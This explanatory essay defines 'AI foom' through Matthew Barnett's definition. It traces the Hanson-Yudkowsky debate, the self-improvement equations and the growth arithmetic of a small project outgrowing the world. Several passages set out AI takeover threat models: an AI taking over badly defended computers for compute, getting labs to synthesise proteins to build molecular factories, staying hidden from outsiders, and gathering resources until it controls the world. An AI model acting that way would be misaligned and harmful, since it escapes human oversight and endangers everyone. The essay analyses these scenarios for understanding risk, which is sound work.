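# What counts as AI foom: one AI outgrowing the rest of civilization while humans are still in charge

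## What the word means and how one definition bounds it

"Foom" is slang, common in discussions of AI risk, for a scenario in which one artificial intelligence quickly becomes more powerful than everyone else put together. Most people who use the word don't define it precisely, but Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, did so in 2023. By his definition, foom happens if one AI agent, or a collective of AIs that behaves as one agent, "quickly becomes much more powerful than the rest of civilization combined" while humans are still mostly in charge. He also clarified what he meant by "quickly" and "much more powerful", and excluded one kind of takeover.

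Barnett used to work at Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI. Fortune reported that he and two Epoch colleagues, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, were joining a startup called Mechanize. The three founded it in 2025, according to eWeek's *Google’s $1.5 Billion AI Coding Play Could Escalate Its Fight With OpenAI*. Mechanize builds simulated workplaces, tests and training data that teach AI agents to do complex jobs. IT之家's Chinese-language article *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026) relays a September 2026 Business Insider report that Google has completed a deal for the startup's talent. Besiroglu has been at Google DeepMind since August, and more than ten engineers reportedly went too. The article says Mechanize has lost its founding team, but Besiroglu is the only founder it names. Barnett's choice of company fits a forecast behind his definition. He expects ordinary AI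 to take over most human work before any single system can foom.

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out actions over many steps. A program that finds a flight, pays for it and enters the trip in a calendar is acting as an agent, while a chatbot that only explains how to book the flight is not. A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work, including research. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. LessWrong, the forum and wiki where much of this vocabulary developed, distinguishes a soft takeoff, which takes years or decades, from a hard takeoff, which takes minutes, days or months.

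Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which an AI improves its own design, which makes it better at making the next improvement. The mathematician I. J. Good called this loop an "intelligence explosion" when it continues until it produces superintelligence. Self-improvement and a fast takeoff can each happen without the other, though people often treat them as the same thing. AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles, points out that a hard takeoff does not require self-improvement, since human engineers might produce a big enough jump on their own. It also cites Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, who thinks an intelligence explosion is very likely but still predicts a slow takeoff.

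### A sound that became a technical term

Foom is shorthand for an intelligence explosion with a hard takeoff, not an acronym. This definition is still on LessWrong's wiki page *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, in answer to a reader who asked in July 2011 what the letters stood for. He had skimmed the main texts, where everyone used the word as if its meaning were obvious. AISafety.info guesses that the word may imitate the noise one imagines a substance making as it instantly expands to a huge volume.

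Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), debated AI foom in late 2008 through several dozen posts on the blog Overcoming Bias. They debated again in person in June 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street Capital, and MIRI collected the whole exchange in a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Both expected very fast change eventually, but they disagreed about where it would happen. Yudkowsky expected local growth, a sudden jump inside one project or system driven by recursive self-improvement, while Hanson expected global growth, which would be more gradual and spread over many parties.

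The debate popularized the word "foom" but didn't settle its meaning. The book's foreword describes foom as generally intelligent AIs improving their own capabilities very quickly. This description doesn't compare an AI with anyone else, so a hundred rival AIs improving at the same rate would all be fooming. In the debate, Yudkowsky used the word for a level of ability at which an AI is far smarter than anything else around and can quickly deliver technologies that would take humans decades. He expected the rise to take weeks or hours, but an AI could in principle reach the same level slowly.

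Later usage is just as inconsistent. LessWrong's entry on takeoff notes that people casually call any takeoff "AI FOOM", but later gives the word as another name for hard takeoff only. Under the first usage, a takeoff lasting thirty years is a foom. AISafety.info treats the word as "more or less a synonym" of hard takeoff, whatever the cause. In a later post, *Foom Update*, Hanson links the foom scenario to self-reflection and self-improvement, and he took the near-total absence of both in the AI systems of the time as evidence that progress was not heading toward foom. Jacob Cannell uses the word more narrowly in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023), where the AI becomes orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more intelligent in days or hours and then dismantles humanity.

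Two people can agree on every event in a story about the future and still disagree about whether it contains a foom. Suppose that human engineers spend two years building an AI that could defeat the rest of the world, and nobody else understands what is happening until they can no longer stop it. Barnett would call this a foom. Cannell would not, because two years is too long, and Hanson probably would not either, because the AI did not improve itself.

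### The clauses, one at a time

Barnett put his definition at the head of a list of reasons for doubting that foom will happen. In his experience, people who think foom is more likely are often more pessimistic about AI, and he wanted critics to see exactly which belief they would have to change to change his mind. That purpose explains some of the choices below, especially the last.

The growth must come from *one agent*, which can be a single AI or a group of AIs that pursue shared goals closely enough to count as one (an agentic collective). Four movers carrying a piano count as one agent in this sense because they share an aim, adjust to each other at every step, and would have to be dealt with as a unit by anyone who wanted to stop them. Drivers travelling the same way on a motorway do not, because each has a separate destination and nobody could bargain with them or fight them as a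 group. Likewise, a million copies of one AI model working for a million different customers are not one agent just because they share their code. Barnett does not specify how close the coordination has to be, and a group of AIs could easily fall between these two cases.

This condition builds Yudkowsky's side of the 2008 disagreement into the meaning of the word. If growth is global, with thousands of firms and their AIs becoming enormously more capable together, it isn't a foom, however much the world changes.

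Barnett counts growth as happening *quickly* if other coalitions and entities, including other AIs, either do not notice it until too late or could not prevent it even if they wanted to. Growth can therefore be quick even if it takes years. Dry rot that spreads under a floor for two years is quick in this sense if nobody notices it until a joist gives way and there is nothing left to save, whereas a kettle that boils in three minutes is not quick if somebody is standing next to it, ready to switch it off.

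Barnett's definition refers to what others could do if they wanted to. So if governments or rival companies watch an AI pull ahead, have the means to stop it, and decide not to, perhaps because they are making money from it, then the growth was not quick and the outcome is not a foom, though it may still be a disaster. The term covers only cases in which the rest of the world never had a real chance to respond. In practice, negligence might be hard to tell apart from inability, since a coalition that fails to act can always claim that it had no way to.

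An AI is *much more powerful than the rest combined* if it could beat everyone else together in a conflict, comfortably and without much risk. A modern chess program meets this condition within chess, since it hardly ever loses, even to an entire club whose members consult on each move. The biggest child in a playground doesn't meet it if he can beat any of the others one at a time but would lose to all of them together. A boxer with a sixty per cent chance of winning doesn't meet it either, because a forty per cent chance of losing is a large risk.

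The condition measures relative power, so the capability an AI needs to meet it changes as the rest of the world does. The same AI could be far above the rest of the world in one decade and only first among many in the next, if others have acquired good AI of their own. The condition also concerns what the AI could do in a fight, so the fight doesn't have to take place.

Barnett thinks this bar is very high, and much of his scepticism comes from that. In his view, an AI only moderately smarter than the smartest humans, by about the margin that separated OpenAI's GPT-4 from GPT-3, would not clear it. Stories of foom usually give the AI some decisive technology, such as machines that build things molecule by molecule. But such a technology needs tools, those tools need other tools, and most of them take trial and error. An AI working apart from the rest of civilization would have to invent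 all of it. Barnett compares this to one person in 1950 trying to invent the microprocessors of 2023 with none of the equipment now used to make them. Someone who thinks that many fast copies of a human-level AI would be enough disagrees with Barnett about how hard the condition is to satisfy, but can still mean the same thing by "foom".

The condition that humans are still mostly in charge applies to the moment when the AI outgrows the rest of civilization. Afterward, humans may control nothing, or only what the AI leaves to them. An airline crew using autopilot meets the condition because the pilots chose the destination and can take back the controls, even though the software does nearly all the flying. A constitutional monarch who signs every law parliament sends over doesn't meet it, because someone else has made all the decisions.

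Barnett gives no test for "mostly". The word presumably still applies if AI writes the software, runs the warehouses and drafts the legislation, but elected humans can still refuse and enforce their refusal. It is much less clear whether it applies if they can refuse but no longer understand what they are refusing.

Barnett's definition excludes a superintelligence that takes over after AI that is not superintelligent has already made humans obsolete, on the ground that controlling it would then be the job of those earlier AIs, not ours. By analogy, a newcomer to a family firm who forces out the founder while the founder still runs the business would count. If the founder had already retired and no longer had any say, a newcomer who used the same methods to force out the replacement managers would not count.

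Strictly speaking, excluding cases where earlier AI has already made people obsolete adds little to the requirement that humans be mostly in charge, because obsolete people are hardly in charge. Barnett spells out the exclusion because it bears on the last item on his list of doubts. He forecasts that ordinary AI will spread fast enough to transform the world, and move humans out of positions of power, before anyone builds a system that can foom. If he is right, this exclusion alone rules out foom in his sense, whatever a superintelligence does later. Critics have attacked it more than any other part of the definition.

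### What Barnett leaves open

The definition covers an AI that gets ahead by any means, including recursive self-improvement, a brilliant idea, a sudden purchase of hardware, and theft. Because the definition uses the word "powerful" rather than "intelligent", an AI that gained its lead mainly by acquiring factories and money would also count.

Barnett argues, separately from his definition, that a foom in something like today's world would need a sudden jump in effective compute, which is the computation used to train a model, adjusted for better algorithms. For the largest training run, he puts that jump at more than four orders of magnitude, a factor of over ten thousand, within one year. He doubts that any one insight or stock of unused hardware could supply it, partly because companies already buy and use hardware as fast as they can. If an AI outgrew civilization without a jump of that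 size, Barnett's forecast would be wrong, but the event would still count as a foom under his definition.

Barnett also sets no length of time. LessWrong's entry says minutes, days or months, and Cannell says days or hours, but Barnett measures speed only by whether others can react. This stays close to what people fear, which is having no chance to respond, but nobody can judge it from a graph alone. To say whether growth was quick, one has to know who was watching, what they could see, and what they could have done.

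Barnett's definition also doesn't depend on whether the AI's goals are good. An AI that could defeat the whole world but spends its time curing diseases has foomed just as much as one that attacks. Cannell's usage excludes the disease-curing AI because it makes the destruction of humanity part of foom. The distinction between power and goals came up in the original debate. While listing conditions that let one competitor pull far ahead of the others, such as unequal resources and few leaks of information, Hanson described an innovation that let one party dominate as "unfriendly". Yudkowsky objected in the comments that he used that word for an AI's final values and behaviour. He wrote that a mind more powerful than any other which "doesn’t run around killing people or telling them what to do" could be quite friendly. Hanson apologized and said he had reworded the sentence.

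The table below states the conditions as questions. A case is a foom in Barnett's sense only if every answer is yes.

| Condition | Question to put to a case |
|---|---|
| One agent | Is it a single AI that pulls ahead, or a group of AIs with shared goals that acts as one? |
| Quickly | Do all the others, including other AIs, notice too late or lack any means to prevent it? |
| Much more powerful | Could the agent beat everyone else combined in a conflict, at little risk to itself? |
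| Humans mostly in charge | At the time it pulls ahead, do humans still make most of the decisions that matter? |
| No earlier automation | Does it happen before AI short of superintelligence has made humans obsolete? |

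## A program that rewrites itself

People first used "foom" for a story of recursive self-improvement, in which an unremarkable program far surpasses the people who built it within days. Most of Yudkowsky's 2008 argument for this story is about how one machine would grow, which is only part of what Barnett's definition requires.

### The improver that hardly changed

The argument starts from history, with a June 2008 post that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint. In it, Yudkowsky groups natural selection and human thought together as "optimization processes", which hit very small targets in a very large space of possibilities. A working car is a small target because jumbling its parts at random would almost never produce something that rolls, let alone a car as good as the original. So whenever we find a car or a cat, some optimization process produced it, and Yudkowsky asks whether that process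 itself improved.

Natural selection produced cats through a process of mutation, recombination and reproduction that is far simpler than a cat's anatomy. Each adaptation opened the way to others, so organisms improved faster and faster, but genes very rarely changed how selection itself worked. Yudkowsky counts cells, DNA and sexual recombination as exceptions. He thinks any smart programmer would come up with ideas of that kind in the first ten minutes of designing a system.

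In his account, the human brain plays the same role in science. Discoveries lead to further discoveries, but the people who make them have brains with the same parts as those of the first farmers. Writing and the scientific method did change how people think, though he regards both as shallow compared with a change to the brain itself. The first person to work out Bayes's theorem, the rule for updating a belief on new evidence, could not rewrite his own brain to follow it.

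A self-rewriting AI would also improve the part of itself that finds improvements. Something would stay fixed, at first the machine code and ultimately the laws of physics, but neither designs anything. Yudkowsky concludes that graphs of past progress against time are a poor guide to such a system. Even if each unit of design effort produced as much improvement as before, the amount of effort would grow as the system improved.

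He expected an AI that rewrites itself to either get nowhere or take off. A weak AI would fail, like a chimpanzee told to redesign its own brain, but an AI would take off if its changes helped it make further changes. He contrasted this with a series of drugs that each add five IQ points. In that world, he could believe in an economy that doubles every seven years or so, because the brain would have changed only slightly and past trends would still roughly apply.

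Hanson reasons that if this account is right and changes to the improver matter most, the arrival of human culture should have raised growth rates far more than farming or industry did. He finds that the three increases were of similar size. He also doubts that writing caused farming, since few people could write and what they wrote did little for farming. He attributes industry to networks of specialists rather than to scientific thinking, which had appeared in many earlier times and places without much effect.

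I think Hanson has the better argument about the history, but he doesn't show that a self-rewriting AI would grow at an ordinary rate, since no farmer or factory owner could redesign a brain. His objection leaves Yudkowsky without a past example, so Yudkowsky's case has to rest on the mechanism of self-rewriting. Yudkowsky more or less accepted this, calling his reasoning analogical and good at best for qualitative predictions.

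### "AI Go Foom"

In November 2008 Hanson tried to prod Yudkowsky into fully stating his view. When Yudkowsky didn't answer, Hanson wrote the statement for him and titled it "AI Go Foom". In Hanson's version, a machine can rewrite all of its code and redesign its hardware, while people mostly change themselves only by thinking new thoughts. A mind that has no fixed limits and concentrates on improving itself can keep improving, slowly while it is dumb and faster as it gets smarter. The system that grows faster eventually wins, however far behind it starts. If its growth advantage is large enough, one computer could within a few days go from less than human intelligence to being able to take over the world.

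Yudkowsky preferred his own wording, in which growth is flat below some threshold and "FOOM" above it. He gave the example of a labourer pushing a wheelbarrow at constant speed, so a graph of its position is a straight line. If the barrow's speed were proportional to the distance it had travelled, the graph would be exponential.

By the end of the month, Hanson said he found the speed hardest to accept. A doubling roughly every hour was far faster than earlier growth, and far faster than most AI researchers he had talked to expected. He put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1%, and understood Yudkowsky's estimate to be over 10%.

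### What the equations show

Yudkowsky wrote the wheelbarrow picture as a pair of equations in December 2008. Let *y* be the level of ability reached, *t* the time and *m* a constant rate. An improver that never changes gives

y = mt

which is a straight line, like the total interest from a bond whose owner never reinvests. If the results feed back into the improver, then

dy/dt = my

so the rate of improvement is proportional to the level already reached. The solution is the compound-interest curve, y = e^(mt), if *y* starts at 1.

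He thought a real AI would have a chain of these feedback loops, which should either peter out or run away. Steady growth at a pace comfortable for humans would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate, which he compared to flying through a keyhole.

A reader objected that *m* can take any value. Ability doubles about every 35 years if *m* is 0.02 per year, and about every four months if *m* is 2 per year. Both curves are exponential, and no value of *m* separates slow growth from fast. Without an estimate of *m*, the equation gives no reason to expect either a stall or an explosion.

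The reader is right about the equation Yudkowsky wrote down. But a slightly more general one is kinder to his intuition:

dy/dt = y^k

Here *k* measures how strongly present ability feeds into further improvement. The table follows *y* from a starting value of 1.

| *k* | Solution | *y* at t = 1.9 | What happens later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1 + t/2)² | about 3.8 | Growth continues, but by a shrinking percentage |
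| 1 | e^t | about 6.7 | Growth continues by a constant percentage |
| 1.5 | 1/(1 − t/2)² | 400 | *y* becomes infinite at t = 2 |

The dividing line is k = 1, and a modest change in the strength of the feedback makes an enormous difference. No actual machine becomes infinitely capable, and Yudkowsky said he wasn't literally predicting that. The infinity means only that the equation must stop applying to the machine before t = 2.

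Growth below the line does not die out, though. With k = 0.5 and time measured in days, *y* passes 250,000 after a thousand days. With k = 1.5 and time measured in centuries, the explosion is two hundred years away. Growth stalls only under a different equation, in which the improvements run out. So "flat or foom" is a judgement about real AI systems and doesn't follow from the mathematics alone.

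### Whether each improvement pays for the next

Five years later, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) restated the problem as one about returns on investment. He asked whether an AI that uses its intelligence to make itself more intelligent gains enough to keep improving. He illustrated the threshold for self-sustaining improvement with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks in Chicago in December 1942.

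In that pile each neutron led, on average, to 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled in intensity every two minutes. It was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out late. If the prompt neutrons alone had reached the same factor, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Enrico Fermi, who ran the experiment, understood uranium well enough to stop in time. Nobody understands the design of minds that well, so Yudkowsky didn't expect anyone to calculate the threshold in advance. He also warned that uranium atoms are not intelligent and that the comparison proves nothing about AI.

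If an AI's factor is below one, the result is what he called an "intelligence fizzle". Suppose that *w* units of work on self-improvement return only log(*w*) more units. An AI that starts with 1,000 units gets back about 6.908. If it adds those to the original 1,000 and tries again, it gets 6.915, and after that the figure barely changes. In a fizzle, a million copies of the mathematician John von Neumann get only a little more done than one, and building them isn't worth the money.

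*The Curve of Capability*, a LessWrong post, gives everyday evidence for returns like these. It compares two computer upgrades, one that added half a megabyte of memory in the late 1980s and one that added 2,048 megabytes about two decades later. The later upgrade was about four thousand times larger but felt about the same, because each doubled the computer's memory. The post reports a similar pattern in chess programs, which gain roughly the same number of rating points from each doubling of computing power.

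Yudkowsky responded to the chess example in 2008. People seem to improve at chess roughly in proportion to the hours they study, because they learn the game's regularities instead of searching through moves. The steep diminishing returns of simple methods therefore need not apply to sophisticated ones. For AI he relied mainly on human evolution. Natural selection put roughly constant pressure on our ancestors' brains, and later gains in intelligence don't seem to have taken exponentially longer than earlier ones. This is decent evidence that returns don't collapse on the way up to human level, but much weaker evidence that they hold up above it, as a fast takeoff requires.

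He also argued that even poor returns on added computing power might be enough. Suppose an AI running on a thousand processors would need fifty years to carry out the improvements it has already planned. It then rents computers across the internet, or takes over badly defended ones, until it has 10,000 times the computing power. Even if this makes it only ten times faster, the fifty years become five, and every later improvement also runs on the larger machine. The weak point in this argument is the supply of computers. Barnett doubts there is enough idle hardware for a jump of that size, and owners of computers already in use tend to notice when their own work stops running.

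Some readers said that the loop already exists, since engineers use computers to design the next generation of computers. Yudkowsky replied in *Sustained Strong Recursion* by considering how progress at the chipmaker Intel would change if its engineers had much older or much newer computers. He guessed that the time for chips to double in power would go from eighteen months to perhaps nineteen with the older computers or seventeen with the newer ones, because computing power wasn't the main thing holding the engineers back.

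I find this convincing about chips, but the same reasoning can count against a foom. An AI that writes better code may still have to wait for experiments to finish or for a factory to deliver hardware. So Yudkowsky reserves "intelligence explosion" for an AI that can reinvest its gains quickly, without building chip factories first.

A program can also improve itself once and then stop. One commenter on Yudkowsky's posts gave the example of a program that learns to write more efficient loops. It applies the trick to its own code, becomes faster, and has no further improvements to make. A compiler, which translates programmers' code into machine code, behaves like this when it compiles itself. Yudkowsky agreed, and had used compilers to make the same point. His argument requires each improvement to lead to others for a long time, and the disagreement was over whether an AI near human level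 could sustain that.

### Less than a week or more than a century

In *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc* (2008), Yudkowsky makes a separate argument about speed. He counts time in steps of a processor that runs at two billion steps a second. He claims that any AI that fooms will probably do so in fewer than 10^15 steps or more than 10^19, because the region in between "isn't all that wide a target".

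The conversion into calendar time is simple:

10^15 ÷ (2 × 10^9) = 500,000 seconds, or about six days

10^19 ÷ (2 × 10^9) = 5,000,000,000 seconds, or about 160 years

Almost everything people would call a gradual takeoff falls between these two. Yudkowsky thinks the middle looks likely to us only because we live on that timescale. He gives the example of a man who put his odds in a new lottery at fifty-fifty because he would either win or lose, which gave one winning combination as much weight as millions of losing ones. Yudkowsky adds that if the slow branch turned out to be right, a faster AI would get there first.

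The argument's conclusion depends almost entirely on the range of steps a foom could take, which the argument doesn't supply. The middle region covers four factors of ten. If a foom could take anywhere from one step to 10^27, roughly the age of the universe at this speed, and each factor of ten were equally likely, the middle would get about 15% of the probability. But nobody expects a foom in a billionth of a second. If the plausible range runs from 10^12 steps (about eight minutes) to 10^20 (about 1,600 years), the middle gets half. Yudkowsky himself called this version of the argument "pretty naive".

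Counting steps also leaves out everything that happens outside a processor. Another reader pointed out that humans would do all the work, perhaps for many years, until the AI could take over its own development. Even then, it would need people to build its parts for a while.

In *What I Think, If Not Why*, which he posted two days later, Yudkowsky wrote that his argument would still hold if foom took two years instead of one week. Two years is about 10^17 steps, in the middle of the range he had just called an unlikely target.

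The two-year version is more interesting for Barnett's definition because governments and rivals would have time to act if they knew what was going on. In a week, hardly anyone outside the project could organize a response. Hanson noted in the comments that if the AI were visible after one year, the world might have another year to destroy it. The reply was that keeping a secret for two years is difficult but hardly unheard of.

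Other readers argued about whether the project could be kept secret. Some pointed to Apple and to hedge funds, which keep their plans or their code secret fairly well. One asked what the project would do about an insider who threatened to go public unless the others changed the AI's goals. Another suggested that the AI might be visible all along as the best search engine available, so many people would want to keep it running. Even steep growth wouldn't count as quick in Barnett's sense if people could have switched the AI off but chose not to.

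### Smarter than anything else around

In a post called "Recursive Self-Improvement", Yudkowsky described FOOM as "way the hell smarter than anything else around". He thought such an AI could quickly deliver technologies that would probably include full-scale molecular nanotechnology, machinery that builds things molecule by molecule. *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement*, a later LessWrong thread for discussing the post again, dates it to 1 December 2008.

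A LessWrong commenter found this definition odd because it describes a level of ability rather than a process. Nanotechnology might be homework in the 29th century, he wrote, but nobody would call that a foom. He wanted the word to refer to rapid progress. Another reader suggested that Yudkowsky had been describing the result of a foom. That seems the most sensible reading, since the same passage gives the timescale separately, as weeks or hours. Barnett's definition avoids the problem because it has separate conditions for how powerful the AI is and how it got there.

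The term "recursive self-improvement" is also used more loosely now. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, applies it to everything from cases where humans still do almost all the work to cases where AI does most of it. A laboratory whose engineers get a little help from their own models would count. Recursive self-improvement in this sense can go on for years without producing anything that Yudkowsky or Barnett would call a foom.

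"Smarter than anything else around" at least compares an AI with others, while the equations describe only one system. If ten AIs started together on the steepest curve in the table, they would all grow explosively and none would pull ahead.

If one AI starts at 1 and a rival starts at 0.9, the leader is about 11% ahead. By t = 1.9, the lead has shrunk to about 5% with k = 0.5 and is still about 11% with k = 1. With k = 1.5, the leader has reached 400 and the rival only 92. Strong feedback can therefore turn a small head start into a large lead, which is the part of Yudkowsky's picture that matters most for relative power.

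The leader still may not outgrow all its rivals combined. With ten such rivals, their combined total at t = 1.9 is about 920, against the leader's 400. The leader passes their combined total only at about t = 1.95, and by t = 1.99 it is at 40,000 while they are below 3,000. If the equation stops applying before the leader passes them, because the AIs have run out of hardware or of easy improvements, the leader never outgrows the rest combined.

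The example also assumes that no rival copies the leader's ideas, buys its products or steals its code, any of which would narrow the gap. Adding up the rivals' scores is also a crude way to predict the outcome of a fight. Hanson leaves all of this out of his summary, because he compares a machine brain with a human brain and says that the faster grower eventually wins. For Barnett, the AI has to beat a civilization that contains other AIs.

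In his 2013 report, Yudkowsky asks whether "an AI trying to self-improve, or a global population of AIs" could pass the threshold, and he treats whether the explosion would be local or distributed as a separate topic. In the 2008 debate, he defined a winner-take-all technology as one that tends to give a local party the option of becoming the world's single top decision-maker. Whether AI is such a technology depends on things like secrecy, copying and the cost of hardware. A small project would need all of these to favor it to outgrow the world economy.

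### How the case fares on each condition

Yudkowsky's 2008 version of the story describes a foom in Barnett's sense, though it meets some of the conditions much more clearly than others.

A single program that edits itself is about as clear a case of one agent as there could be. The case is less clear if the program runs as many copies. Yudkowsky expected that a carelessly built AI might accidentally change its own values early on, then make them permanent once it was smart enough. Copies whose values drifted apart before then might become rivals.

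The one-week version almost automatically meets the "quickly" condition. The two-year version meets it only if outsiders don't find out in time, or can't do anything about it when they do.

The claim that the AI becomes *much more powerful* depends most on assumptions outside the equations. In his 2013 example, the AI works out how proteins fold, emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, and uses the results to build molecular factories. If that works, the AI may well be able to beat everyone else combined. If it takes years of trial and error with other people's equipment, as Barnett expects, the AI could lose even if it is smarter than anyone alive.

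Yudkowsky's story easily meets the condition that humans are still mostly in charge, because human programmers do the work until the program reaches the threshold, and the rest of the world carries on as usual. A self-improvement loop in Ord's broad sense could take much longer, with AI gradually doing more of the research and perhaps of everything else. By the time one system pulled ahead, people might no longer be making most of the decisions.

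A takeoff counts as a foom only if earlier automation has not already replaced humans in running the world. The AI in the 2008 story is close to powerless shortly before it takes off, so it cannot have made anyone obsolete by then, but other AIs might have. If ordinary AI systems were already running the companies, ministries and armies when the program began to rewrite itself, its takeoff would not count as a foom, even with the same code and the same growth curve.

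## A small project that outgrows the world economy

Hanson has argued since 2008 that a local explosion is very unlikely, but he has described one more carefully than many people who expect it. In 2017 he laid out the usual story step by step. It ends with one small project more powerful than the rest of the world combined, including other AIs, which is very close to Barnett's condition on relative power.

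### From a small team to most of the world's resources

The scenario starts with a single AI system and a small supporting team, whose resources and abilities are tiny on a global scale. The team finds one big innovation in the system's architecture, by which Hanson means a discrete design change with large consequences. This improves the system so much that it and the team soon find several related innovations, which improve it further. Hanson also allows for a version without a brilliant idea, in which the system grows past some natural threshold and becomes disproportionately capable for its size.

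Everyone else, including rival AI teams, improves much less during this period. Once the project combines its innovations, it outperforms the rest of the world combined at one or more key tasks. The task might be theft, where the AI takes resources from others and stops them from taking anything back. Or it might be innovation, where the AI keeps getting better at a wide range of mental work without needing more resources. The AI uses its advantage to gather resources until it has in effect taken over the world. Hanson describes the whole process as taking hours to months.

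Hanson had told nearly the same story a year earlier in his book *The Age of Em*. In the passage, which Muehlhauser (2016) reprints in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, he says the scenario looks suspiciously like the plot of a super-villain comic book. His 2017 comparison is more respectful, likening the AI's advantage to that of the first team to build an atomic bomb, if that team had also had the resources to take over the world with it. The real team depended on a large government for money, uranium and aircraft.

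According to Hanson, a believer in this story has to think that one small team could quickly become better at improving its own system than everybody else combined, including the other teams trying to do the same thing. This is a stronger claim than that machines will one day, or even soon, be far smarter than people, or that a world of smart machines will innovate and grow much faster than ours. All of that could happen with thousands of projects improving side by side, selling each other software and hiring each other's staff, without any of them outgrowing the rest.

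Hanson had made this point in 2014 against *Superintelligence*, a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom drew a graph in which one project's system climbs steeply past a flat line marking humanity's combined intellectual ability. Hanson replied that the line could be flat only if the project shared nothing and everyone else's tools hardly improved. Better software helps people write better software, but it helps outsiders too, so this feedback gives the project an edge only if it is much stronger inside the project. Secrecy also costs money, because a project that sells nothing must fund its growth another way. KatjaGrace (2014) added in *Superintelligence 7*, a LessWrong reading group thread on the book, that most of a system's early improvement comes from the rest of the world. That suggests the rest of the world is improving about as fast at that stage.

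Past innovations give some evidence of how large a single innovation can be. In AI Impacts' 2019 interview *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson calls progress "lumpy" if it arrives in a few big pieces, and he finds little lumpiness in the record. In every academic field, the most cited papers account for a fairly small share of all citations. A graph of the best locomotive available in each year since about 1800 is also pretty smooth. He grants that AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, was a lump, but says it was no bigger than others in seventy years of computing.

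This is decent evidence that an innovation big enough for a foom would be very unusual. It is weaker evidence of how likely the largest innovation in a century is to be that big, and citations measure how much attention an idea got, which is a poor guide to how much it would improve a machine. Hanson accepts that the rise of humans, of farming and of industry may each have come from one underlying innovation, but he argues that in those cases large parts of the world grew together. One reader disagreed about the rise of humans, since our species started with perhaps a few thousand individuals in East Africa and replaced every other hominid. However, that replacement took far longer than months.

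### How long catching up takes

A little arithmetic shows what the story needs. Suppose the AI starts with a share *s* of the world's total capability and doubles its own capability every *d* years, while the rest of the world doubles every *D* years. After *t* years the two sides have

AI: s × 2^(t/d)

Everyone else: (1 − s) × 2^(t/D)

and they are equal when

t = log2((1 − s)/s) ÷ (1/d − 1/D)

The numerator is the number of doublings separating the two sides at the start, and the denominator is the number of doublings the AI gains on everyone else each year. If *s* is one millionth, the AI has to make up about 19.9 doublings. Hanson puts the world economy's current doubling time at fifteen years.

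| AI doubles every | Rest doubles every | Time until they are equal | Growth of the rest by then | Time from 1% of the total to equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 15 years | 20 weeks | about 2% | 6.6 weeks |
| 1 year | 15 years | 21 years | 2.7-fold | 7 years |
| 1 year | 2 years | 40 years | a million-fold | 13 years |

The project's starting size matters surprisingly little. If its capability doubles every week, it needs about ten weeks to catch up with the world when it starts with a thousandth of the world's capability, and about thirty when it starts with a billionth. Hanson doubts that a small project could keep growing so much faster than everyone else, not that something small can become big.

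The formula also shows how much a leak would matter. Suppose the project doubles every week for four weeks, and then everyone else learns its method and doubles every week too. By then the project has about sixteen millionths of the total, and its share stays there because everyone is growing at the same rate. If rivals learned only part of the method, the project would still catch up, but it would take longer. In the last row of the table, everyone else is growing much faster than today, and catching up takes nearly twice as long.

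To count as a foom, the AI must be able to win a war against the rest of the world comfortably and without much risk. An AI that is only as strong as the rest doesn't qualify, because either side could lose. Barnett doesn't say how large an advantage is needed. If tenfold were enough, the AI would have to gain another 3.3 doublings on the rest after drawing level, which would take about three more weeks in the first row of the table, three and a half years in the second and almost seven years in the third.

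The longer cases also fit poorly with Barnett's condition on speed. If an AI takes seven years to go from one per cent of the world's capability to half of it, governments have a lot of time to notice and respond. They might still fail, but it's hard to argue that they had no chance to succeed.

### Money, skill and force

"Capability" in this calculation is a single number that nobody knows how to measure. The most convenient substitute is share of the economy. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) uses it to examine whether the leader in AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage by growing, without attacking anyone. Bostrom uses that term for technological and other advantages large enough for "complete world domination". Forethought concludes that the leader would need to start with more than half of world output, since otherwise everyone else could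 trade among themselves and outgrow it. The leader would also have to stop others from copying its technology, which might be extremely hard.

An appendix considers a single company with a monopoly on the best AI, which would give it control of nearly all the world's mental labour, adjusted for quality. To outgrow the rest of the world, it would also need more machines, buildings and other physical capital than everyone else combined, who have about $400 trillion worth. If it acquires $1 trillion worth, and this capital builds more of itself and doubles every month, the company will have $512 trillion worth after nine months.

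According to the essay, doubling that fast is unlikely immediately after AI reaches human level, and about a year per doubling is a better guess. At that pace nine doublings take nine years, and the monopoly would probably end long before then. A later note says the faster pace is more plausible if the AI's software has already improved rapidly. Either way, this is not a small project. One millionth of $400 trillion is $400 million, and the company starts with 2,500 times that.

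This company would be overwhelmingly superior at the most important task in the economy while owning about 0.25 per cent of the world's physical capital. It is already well on the way to taking over by Hanson's test, which is superiority at a key task, but has barely started by the economic test. Hanson's test detects the change early, but it relies on the AI being able to turn its skill into resources before anyone stops it.

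Economic statistics can also leave out progress inside a project. A commenter in KatjaGrace's thread imagined getting ten thousand times better at building houses and then building one only for himself. Nobody buys anything, so the local economy doesn't grow. An AI that put all its effort into improving itself might likewise have a tiny share of world output until it began using what it had built.

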